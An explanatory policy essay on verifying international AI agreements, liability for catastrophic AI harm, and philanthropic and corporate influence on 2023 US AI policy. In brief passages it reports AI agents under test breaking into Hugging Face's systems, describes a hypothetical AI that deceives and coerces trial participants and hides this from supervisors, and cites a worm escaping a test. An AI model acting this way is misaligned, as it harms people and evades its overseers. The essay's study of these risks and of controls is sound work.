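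This accounting cannot find a facility that a country has not declared. To find one, the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Inspectors can then take samples at the suspected site. At three sites in Iran, they found particles of man-made uranium that the government struggled to explain.

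The agency acquired these powers only after decades and a near disaster. It opened in 1957, the treaty took effect in 1970, and for years inspectors concentrated on declared facilities. Inspectors missed secret ones that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments discovered that Iraq had come close to making a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. They then negotiated Additional Protocols, agreements that let inspectors into many more places at short notice. Baker found no known major failure in countries that accepted both sets of rules, but very few of those countries are known to have tried to cheat.

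### Chips, weights and software

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Model weights and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How someone gets more | Mines, reactors and enrichment plants | Purchases from a few manufacturers | Copying a file |
| What an inspector can count | Kilograms of each material | Chips, by serial number | Nothing reliable |
| Signs of a secret programme | Radioactive particles, specialised buildings | Large purchases, heavy use of electricity | Almost none |
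| How much is dangerous | A few kilograms | Fewer chips each year, as methods improve | One copy |

The comparison works best for chips. According to Shavit, fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so governments could in principle count the output and record who owned each chip. But those records would not show what a chip had been used for. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but instruments can measure how enriched the uranium is. Chips that train a medical model look no different from chips that train a hacking model or simulate the climate.

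Model weights are harder for an international agency to control. Anyone who obtains them can copy them without leaving a trace, and can often run the model on ordinary gaming hardware. The agency might catch a country training a forbidden model but would have little chance of recovering the copies.

Better software also lowers the number of chips that inspectors need to watch for. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, but a dangerous model that needed 10,000 chips when governments signed a treaty might need only 100 four years later, at the rate of progress that Ho, Trager and colleagues cited in their July 2023 paper on international institutions.

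AI may also leave less time to react. A country's nuclear "breakout time" is how long it would need to make a weapon once it decided to break the rules. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests that the equivalent for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he thinks the most dangerous activities might still take months. Monthly inspections would be useless if a breakout took only hours. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help, but says nobody knows which risks this would work for.

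### What researchers had designed by August 2023

Shavit's March 2023 plan, which relied on chips saving occasional copies of model weights, was the most detailed. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and he estimated how many inspectors this would take. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, each performing 3 × 10^15 operations per second, and someone secretly trains a model with 10^25 operations over 30 days. The training run needs

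10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 30) ≈ 1,290 chips

or about 0.013% of the total. If each chip saves a copy at random about once every ten days, 95% of the 1,290 will have saved at least one during the month. A chip chosen at random therefore has about a 0.0122% chance of holding evidence. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors must examine n chips, where

(1 − 0.000122)^n = 0.1

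This gives about 19,000 chips a month, or 230,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job needs about 230 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The number of inspectors was therefore manageable, but they would have needed tools that did not exist, above all a way to confirm, with little computation, that a developer's record of its training run matched the saved weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Researchers had proposed repeating only selected parts, but others had already found ways to fool that test with false records. Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem.

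He also had no dependable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing. Until someone found one, he wrote, some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, and a government could use those chips to train AI in secret.

A month later, Baker asked whether countries would tolerate such inspections. He argued that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear powers had already accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were. Under a later treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less.

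The preparation was the hard part. Someone had to invent an affordable way to check a chip without exposing the owner's data and software, as the equivalent of the soft cover. Governments also had to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later, as they had with the IAEA. Baker called these "tall orders", and his argument covered only very large training runs on specialised chips.

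Ho, Trager and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared four kinds of institution: a scientific commission, a body to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint safety research project. The standards body is closest to what OpenAI's leaders had asked for. The paper described its functions and the existing organisations it might copy, but left open which systems it would cover, how it could write standards fast enough and why countries would join, though access to advanced AI or computing power was one possible reward. The paper also warned that negotiations over verification are always difficult and often fail.

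In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization designed to avoid part of this problem. It would certify countries, much as the UN's aviation agency checks whether national authorities enforce air safety rules. Each country's regulator would oversee its companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer secrets. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

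This plan was more practical in August 2023 than checking millions of chips. Its schedule called for a global summit to set milestones and for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. But governments would first need common minimum standards, and most would need to create a regulator. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell from a phone whether an engineer designed it with a forbidden model. Trager and colleagues left out military AI, where governments have most reason to distrust each other.

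### The four tests

None of the four conditions for setting up a nuclear-style agency for AI was met in 2023. The proposals described what the agency should do, but none was a treaty that governments could sign. Nobody had legal authority to inspect another country's data centres, and the IAEA's powers covered nuclear material, not data centres. Shavit had outlined a way to measure compliance, but key parts of it were missing. No existing body had inspectors who knew how to examine AI chips.

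Biden's reporting rule used the same quantity, training compute, and was ready that autumn. The American government could rely on companies' own figures because it had legal power over companies that misled it. It had no such power over China, and an international rule between rivals needs evidence that does not depend on the honesty of the country under suspicion.

### Did governments want an agency?

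A lack of verification technology may not be the main reason governments did nothing. They have sometimes signed arms agreements they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed its weapons programme (Wasil et al., 2024). If governments had badly wanted a treaty on AI in 2023, they could have signed a weak one.

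Countries have also failed to reach agreement where verification was good. A network designed to have 300 sensor stations monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It was built to verify compliance with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has still not taken effect because several countries whose participation is required have not joined.

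Even when inspectors find a violation, governments may be unable to stop it. In the early 1990s the IAEA discovered that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but diplomacy failed and the country later built nuclear weapons. Quartz cited North Korea when it reported on OpenAI's proposal, and an essay in Lawfare cites Iran, Syria and Russia as examples of the limits of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies.

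In 2023 the political conditions for an international agency were poor. The United States was restricting China's access to AI chips, and although China signed the Bletchley Declaration, it did not join the agreement on testing models. Governments never began a negotiation that could have failed over inspections. Better chips alone would therefore probably not have led to an agency that year.

But the available verification methods can affect what governments want. Countries may refuse a treaty because they expect others to cheat or fear that inspectors will spy on them. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first nuclear arms talks because it feared spying, but accepted them in a 1987 treaty. In Iraq, the shock of 1991 created the political will, and the IAEA could respond quickly because it already had unused legal powers, such as the right to take environmental samples. Verification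 research cannot create political will, but it is most useful in such cases because it can shorten the delay once the will exists.

*Who watches the watchers*, a forum essay on arms control history, found that agreements between two parties tended to have strong inspections, while broader ones gave members more chance to consult but weaker powers to inspect. A worldwide AI agency might therefore have had little power to inspect. An agreement between the United States and China would be more likely to include serious inspections, but it would need the cooperation of the two governments with the most to hide from each other.

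### What had changed by December 2026

Researchers have since studied verification in much more detail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also by Wasil and colleagues, sorts methods by how much cooperation they need. Some need little or none from the suspected country, others need its permission, and others depend on rules for advanced chips. For each, the paper gives historical precedents and ways to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) examines which methods would suit three example policy goals.

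The largest collaboration was *Verification for International AI Governance* (Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include Brundage and Scher. It considers several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank that took part. This is a sensible test because a government preparing to cheat would look for the weakest point. Negotiators now have a much better list of options than in 2023, but they still lack a tested inspection system.

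Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She rated a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. She rated confidential inventories of the hardware in each data centre as much less feasible, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. These inventories are the closest match to the material accounting that is central to the nuclear system, so the most useful tool depends on creating the agency first.

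Chipmakers have made some progress on tracking chips. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server in a known place. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 km away. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. These efforts aim to stop smuggling to China. Location checks could also help an inspector find chips a country had not declared, but they don't show what a chip is computing.

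Treaty proposals have also become more specific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international agency with a chip embargo, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This closely resembles the 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues, but it relies mainly on withholding chips, which are much easier to identify at a border than goods made with AI. Governments have adopted neither proposal, so nobody has gained the legal right to inspect a foreign data centre.

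The clearest institutional change came in August 2025, when the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), which warns that the panel must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, a week before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said that science could not yet guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

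The panel fills one gap from 2023, when no UN body existed to assess the evidence for all governments. It resembles the scientific commission that Ho, Trager, Bengio and colleagues described. But it can only advise. It has no inspectors and cannot give orders to companies or countries.

In September the panel examined an actual loss of control, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing that summer broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents. The panel also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, much as OpenAI's leaders had implied when they called for an agency. But most of the verification plans of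 2023 concerned how developers trained their models. Shavit's chip records could have helped an inspector establish how OpenAI had trained the model behind the agents, but not what the agents did once they were running.

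## Liability for catastrophic harm

The main AI governance measures of 2023 did not address who should pay for harm caused by AI, so when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, liability for any damage was a matter for ordinary law. The G7 Code, the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' commitments to the White House contain nothing on compensation for victims. The Biden administration's order ends with a clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government "or any other person". Presidents routinely include such a clause, so it does not show that officials considered liability and rejected it.

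Victims could still sue under existing law. That law works for many ordinary accidents, but it gives companies too little reason to avoid disasters that would cause more damage than they could pay for.

### What a victim has to prove

Tort law covers most wrongs, other than broken contracts, for which one private party can sue another, such as car crashes and medical malpractice. In the United States, judges have developed most of it case by case, and each state has its own version. Three kinds of claim matter most for AI.

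| Claim | What the victim must prove | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Experts disagree about what reasonable care requires |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm, however careful the company was | Courts rarely add to the list of such activities |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Courts have not settled whether software is a product |

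Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger are standard examples of abnormally dangerous activities. Product liability is often less strict than liability for such activities. A manufacturer is liable for a faulty item from its assembly line even if it inspected every item carefully. But most AI failures would be design failures, for which the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

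Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that negligence claims will achieve much. If a driver hits a pedestrian, he told Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise ask which precaution an AI company neglected, even if no known precaution would have worked. But Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

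Victims must also prove causation. If a company skips a safety test and its model later injures someone, the victim must show that the test would have led the company to fix the model or hold it back. Tracing the harm to a particular model may be even harder, because someone whose bank password is stolen by a criminal may never learn that AI was involved. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers keep much fuller safety documentation, partly so that courts can establish who was responsible.

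Existing law would cover some AI disasters fairly well. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm that escapes from the test and damages millions of machines. They thought a careless developer could already be liable for that damage, though the developer might not be able to pay for it.

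### When the harm exceeds what a company owns

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the result of each under strict liability, assuming the company must pay for any disaster but can lose no more than it owns.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Company's expected loss |
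|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society, since it costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But a company that cares only about its own money will choose the basic programme, because the programme's cost plus the company's expected loss comes to $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

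Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a company that takes more care has a better chance of owing nothing. His figures only partly support this. If the advanced programme were enough to satisfy a court, the company would pay $50 million for it and face no liability, which is better than paying $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

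The gap grows with the size of the disaster. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, so a million deaths would amount to $10 trillion. With a 1% chance of such a disaster, the expected harm is

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

or 20 times everything the company owns. Its own expected loss is still only $50 million. And if the disaster killed nearly everyone or shut down the courts, nobody would be left to sue.

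Ramakrishnan also worries that a company facing lawsuits over a disaster it caused but could not pay for might take even bigger risks. It would have little left to lose and might hope to earn enough to survive.

### What lawmakers had written by the end of 2023

The idea of using liability to make AI companies more careful was well known in 2023. In his April list, Muehlhauser asked for clearer liability for physical and financial harm, including harm from poor security. He particularly wanted new rules to cover models that carry out actions.

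In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on a narrower problem. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and AI companies might have tried to claim the same protection for what their models produce. The bill would have removed that defence in cases about generative AI and let victims sue in federal or state court, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Hawley's office. At a July hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal called the White House commitments made four days earlier "unspecific and unenforceable". Hawley said that rights mean nothing to people who cannot enforce them in court.

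The two senators announced a broader framework on 8 September, 52 days before Biden signed his order. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the text, which is five paragraphs long. It called for a licensing system and for "private rights of action", which would let victims themselves sue when AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that courts recognise. It singled out sexual deepfakes, images of child abuse and election interference. It did not propose a way to calculate damages, require insurance or deal with a company that cannot pay. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

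The European Commission had gone further in September 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive with a complete legal text. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached certain safety duties, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. These rules would have made harm easier to trace, but they would not have helped victims of a bankrupt company. The proposal also relied on duties in the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating in 2023.

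The White House could not have filled the gap that October. A president can direct federal agencies and use powers that Congress has already granted, but cannot create a general right for one private party to sue another for damages. Congress or 50 state legislatures would have had to act. Liability passed one of the tests of readiness that the nuclear-style agency failed, because courts already existed to run it. But it lacked a legal text suited to catastrophes, authority to impose that text without legislation, and an accepted way to put a price on a disaster that had not happened.

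### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024) proposed such a method in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in January, less than three months after the order. He argues that a company can never pay for a true catastrophe afterwards, so courts should charge it for the risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. They would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

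In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

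0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million. Weil also suggests paying part of such awards into a fund for AI safety.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in a blog post on "foom liability". His fixed formula would have multiplied damages according to how many items an incident matched on a list of ways that AI could kill everyone. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objected that Hanson's formula was arbitrary, that it gave every item the same weight, and that a court could not always answer yes or no to a question such as whether a system had been improving itself.

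American courts would probably not adopt Weil's plan on their own. They normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that awards far above single-digit multiples of the compensation would seldom be constitutional, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. Two well-known legal economists, Polinsky and Shavell, argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should make up for the cases that victims never bring, whether or not the defendant was malicious, but courts did not follow them. Weil says he does not expect courts to follow him either, so he favours legislation, which could also warn companies in advance.

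A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never occurred, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how a particular system had failed. He adds that errors in individual cases matter less if juries don't consistently estimate too high or too low. This is a fair answer to the objection that the estimates would be imprecise, but companies and insurers would still find the awards very hard to predict until there had been several cases.

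A bigger weakness is that there may be no near miss. Weil's arithmetic makes the company bear the full $2 billion only if a near miss is almost certain. If releasing such a system led to one only 10% of the time, the award would have to be

$2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $20 billion

for the company to expect to pay $2 billion on average. Few companies could pay that, and Weil understood that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. He accepts that his plan works badly for dangers that are unlikely to give a warning.

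Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes basing the award on how much preventing the actual harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The award should be high if the company could have avoided the deception in the drug trial only by making the system more honest in general, and low if a simple filter on recruitment emails would have been enough.

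Ramakrishnan's main objection applies to liability in general. A company that investigates a danger creates documents that victims can later use against it, so liability may discourage it from investigating. Liability may even encourage companies to publish a model's weights, because victims of a cyberattack will then have trouble proving which model the attacker used, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers has logs that could show this. He thinks strict liability makes the problem worse, since the company is liable however careful it was. Weil counters that only strict liability rewards a company for finding safety methods that nobody yet uses. Both effects are plausible, and a legal duty to test and report would make liability less of a deterrent to investigating dangers.

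### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would also require companies to buy insurance before releasing a model, with more cover for more dangerous abilities. A company that underestimated the risk would then have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if it made the same mistake. He prefers this to a licence because the insurer would set a price instead of giving a yes or no. However, insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, and they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. At $10 million a life, a $10 billion policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

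The United States faced a similar problem when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators had to buy what insurance they could get, and Congress capped their total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Operators now buy about $500 million of coverage for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, and victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that.

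Weil reports that van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI, but he rejects it. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less if the operator doesn't bear the full cost of the worst accident. In his view, nobody knows how to make highly capable AI safe, and a cap on liability would remove the incentive to find out. But the nuclear scheme sets aside money for the victims of a disaster, whereas most of the money under Weil's plan would go to victims of earlier, smaller accidents. A shared fund would be harder to build for AI, because only a handful of frontier developers would share the risk, while the nuclear industry spreads its risk over more than 90 reactors.

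Some critics want less liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American innovation has often flourished where the law limits lawsuits, as it does for COVID vaccines and rocket launches. These examples support limiting liability for activities that officials must approve beforehand, as they must for vaccines and launches. AI companies did not need such approval in 2023.

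### From SB 1047 to the bills of 2026

California came closest to a law on catastrophic harm with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. In August, partly on Anthropic's advice, legislators narrowed the bill so that the attorney general could generally seek penalties only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent.

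Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security. Its successor, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking its transparency rules but has no special rule on damages. Another California law from 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

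The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Legislators had already adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, which national governments have until 9 December 2026 to put into their own law. The revised directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, a cap that could be as low as €70 million. But it does not require insurance, and only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

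American courts have begun to hear cases about individual deaths. In 2025, a Florida judge refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her teenage son's suicide. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four others, so the courts will not give a final ruling on them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of another teenager alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Such cases could help establish what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. They do not test what happens when a company cannot pay, because one family's damages will not bankrupt OpenAI.

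Ramakrishnan has become less confident in lawsuits. Days before Newsom's veto, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that stricter regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous abilities were emerging and that independent experts urgently needed the power to check developers' precautions before any harm occurred.

Congress has also returned to liability. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on product liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers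 (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). All three bills were still proposals in October 2026. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which Eastland expects to cause disputes over who pays (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a wider bill. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Weil warned in 2024 that federal rules could displace state tort law, and recommended that any statute include a clause preserving the right to sue. If Congress overrode state tort claims without creating an equivalent, victims would have fewer rights than they had in 2023.

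## The people and money that carried proposals into government

An executive order needed only the president and his advisers, while a federal right to sue over AI disasters would have needed a majority in Congress. In 2023, an outsider who could reach a small group in the White House therefore had a real chance of changing the order's text. Some researchers reached officials by taking government jobs, and others by sending them drafts. Donors paid to train specialists and place them in government offices. Company executives met senior politicians in person.

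Open Philanthropy funded several of the institutions involved. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics argued that this funding gave a few donors, and the AI companies they had ties to, too much influence over policy.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Jason Matheny, who testified for RAND in 2023, had previously run the research agency of the American intelligence services. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET, Georgetown University's think tank on security and technology. He worked in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then took charge of RAND. In September 2023 he also joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

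At the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities, think tanks and some other organisations. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for his work. The Washington Examiner described the arrangement in April 2026, using documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

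The law also allows an outside organisation to pay the salary. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration under the act, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used it to pay for staff in science offices.

Buchanan's best-known achievement was the restriction on chip sales to China. The Examiner stressed that Anthropic later urged Trump to keep such controls. The restriction went further than CSET, Buchanan's former employer, had recommended in 2020, so he did not simply carry out its published advice.

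### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The amounts in the table come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The two spring dates for RAND come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
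|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Founding the think tank |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support |
| Technology policy fellowship, later run by Horizon | 2022 | $2.9 million | The first group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and research on technology and security |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
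| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |

The grants to CSET add up to $101.9 million. Politico and the Examiner put the total at $97 million, while CSET reported more than $100 million in funding. Politico also reported the biosecurity gift to RAND as $10 million, perhaps because Open Philanthropy increased it later.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy said it was founding a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), because it expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent and thought that good advice would then make a large difference. One of CSET's goals was to prepare people for key policy jobs. Open Philanthropy was therefore deliberately preparing for a policy window, which opened four years later, in 2023.

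Open Philanthropy may not have got the policies it wanted. In the same document, it worried that CSET might attract regulation too early. It also thought that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which could make accidents and arms races more likely. Yet the most prominent policy that former CSET staff helped to produce in government was a set of export controls meant to hold back a rival.

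RAND had annual revenue of more than $350 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. The three gifts of 2023 come to $30 million, less than 9% of that. They mattered more to RAND's work on AI and biosecurity than the percentage suggests, because Matheny could decide how to spend the money and directed it to those subjects. But the last gift arrived in the month Biden signed his order, too late to pay for much of RAND's work on the order.

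### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy programme run by Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first group, with five placed in government offices and ten in think tanks and other non-profits. The grant works out at about $191,000 per fellow, including training and other costs.

Zwetsloot then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service to run the programme independently. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he explained that fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then look for an office to host them. Horizon pays most of them $105,000 a year for one or two years. He said the government had too little in-house technical expertise, and that fellowships were no permanent substitute for it.

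By October 2023, Politico had found Horizon fellows working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing proposal. Other current or former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments.

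The fellows worked in influential places, but those in Congress are unlikely to be the source of the measures adopted that year, because Congress passed none of them. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law. Politico named no fellow in the White House, where officials wrote the executive order. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz cited a newspaper report that Moskovitz was paying for staff at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, but the report appeared more than four months after the order.

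### Drafts from RAND and meetings with executives

RAND staff also sent written proposals to officials. On 19 April 2023, the day Matheny proposed to a Senate subcommittee that reporting be compulsory, Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to Politico, he also asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and said it was "not a RAND report". A RAND spokesperson said the plan was not yet final.

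Alstott had written proposed text weeks before congressional staff asked Akash Wasil for some and learned he had none. But Congress did not have the votes to pass a licensing law. RAND staff also contributed drafts to Biden's order, but it contained no licensing requirement because the president lacked the legal power to impose one.

Cruz wrote in a Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help with it. RAND later said that Matheny had no part in writing the order. Both can be true, because a chief executive can know about his staff's work without taking part in it.

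Executives had more direct access. In September 2023 the heads of large technology companies met senators at a closed forum on AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported complaints that politicians were taking advice mainly from people who stood to profit. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2022, more than Open Philanthropy's five-year founding grant to CSET.

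Companies also had a power that no think tank had, because the July commitments required their consent and any company could refuse a promise it disliked. ARC's researchers could propose testing for self-replication, but they needed OpenAI and Anthropic to agree to it.

### The charge of undue influence

The critics quoted by Politico objected to the arrangement whether or not the fellows were honest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their backers might have a financial interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

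Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April 2023 gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer removed most of his personal interest, though the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospered.

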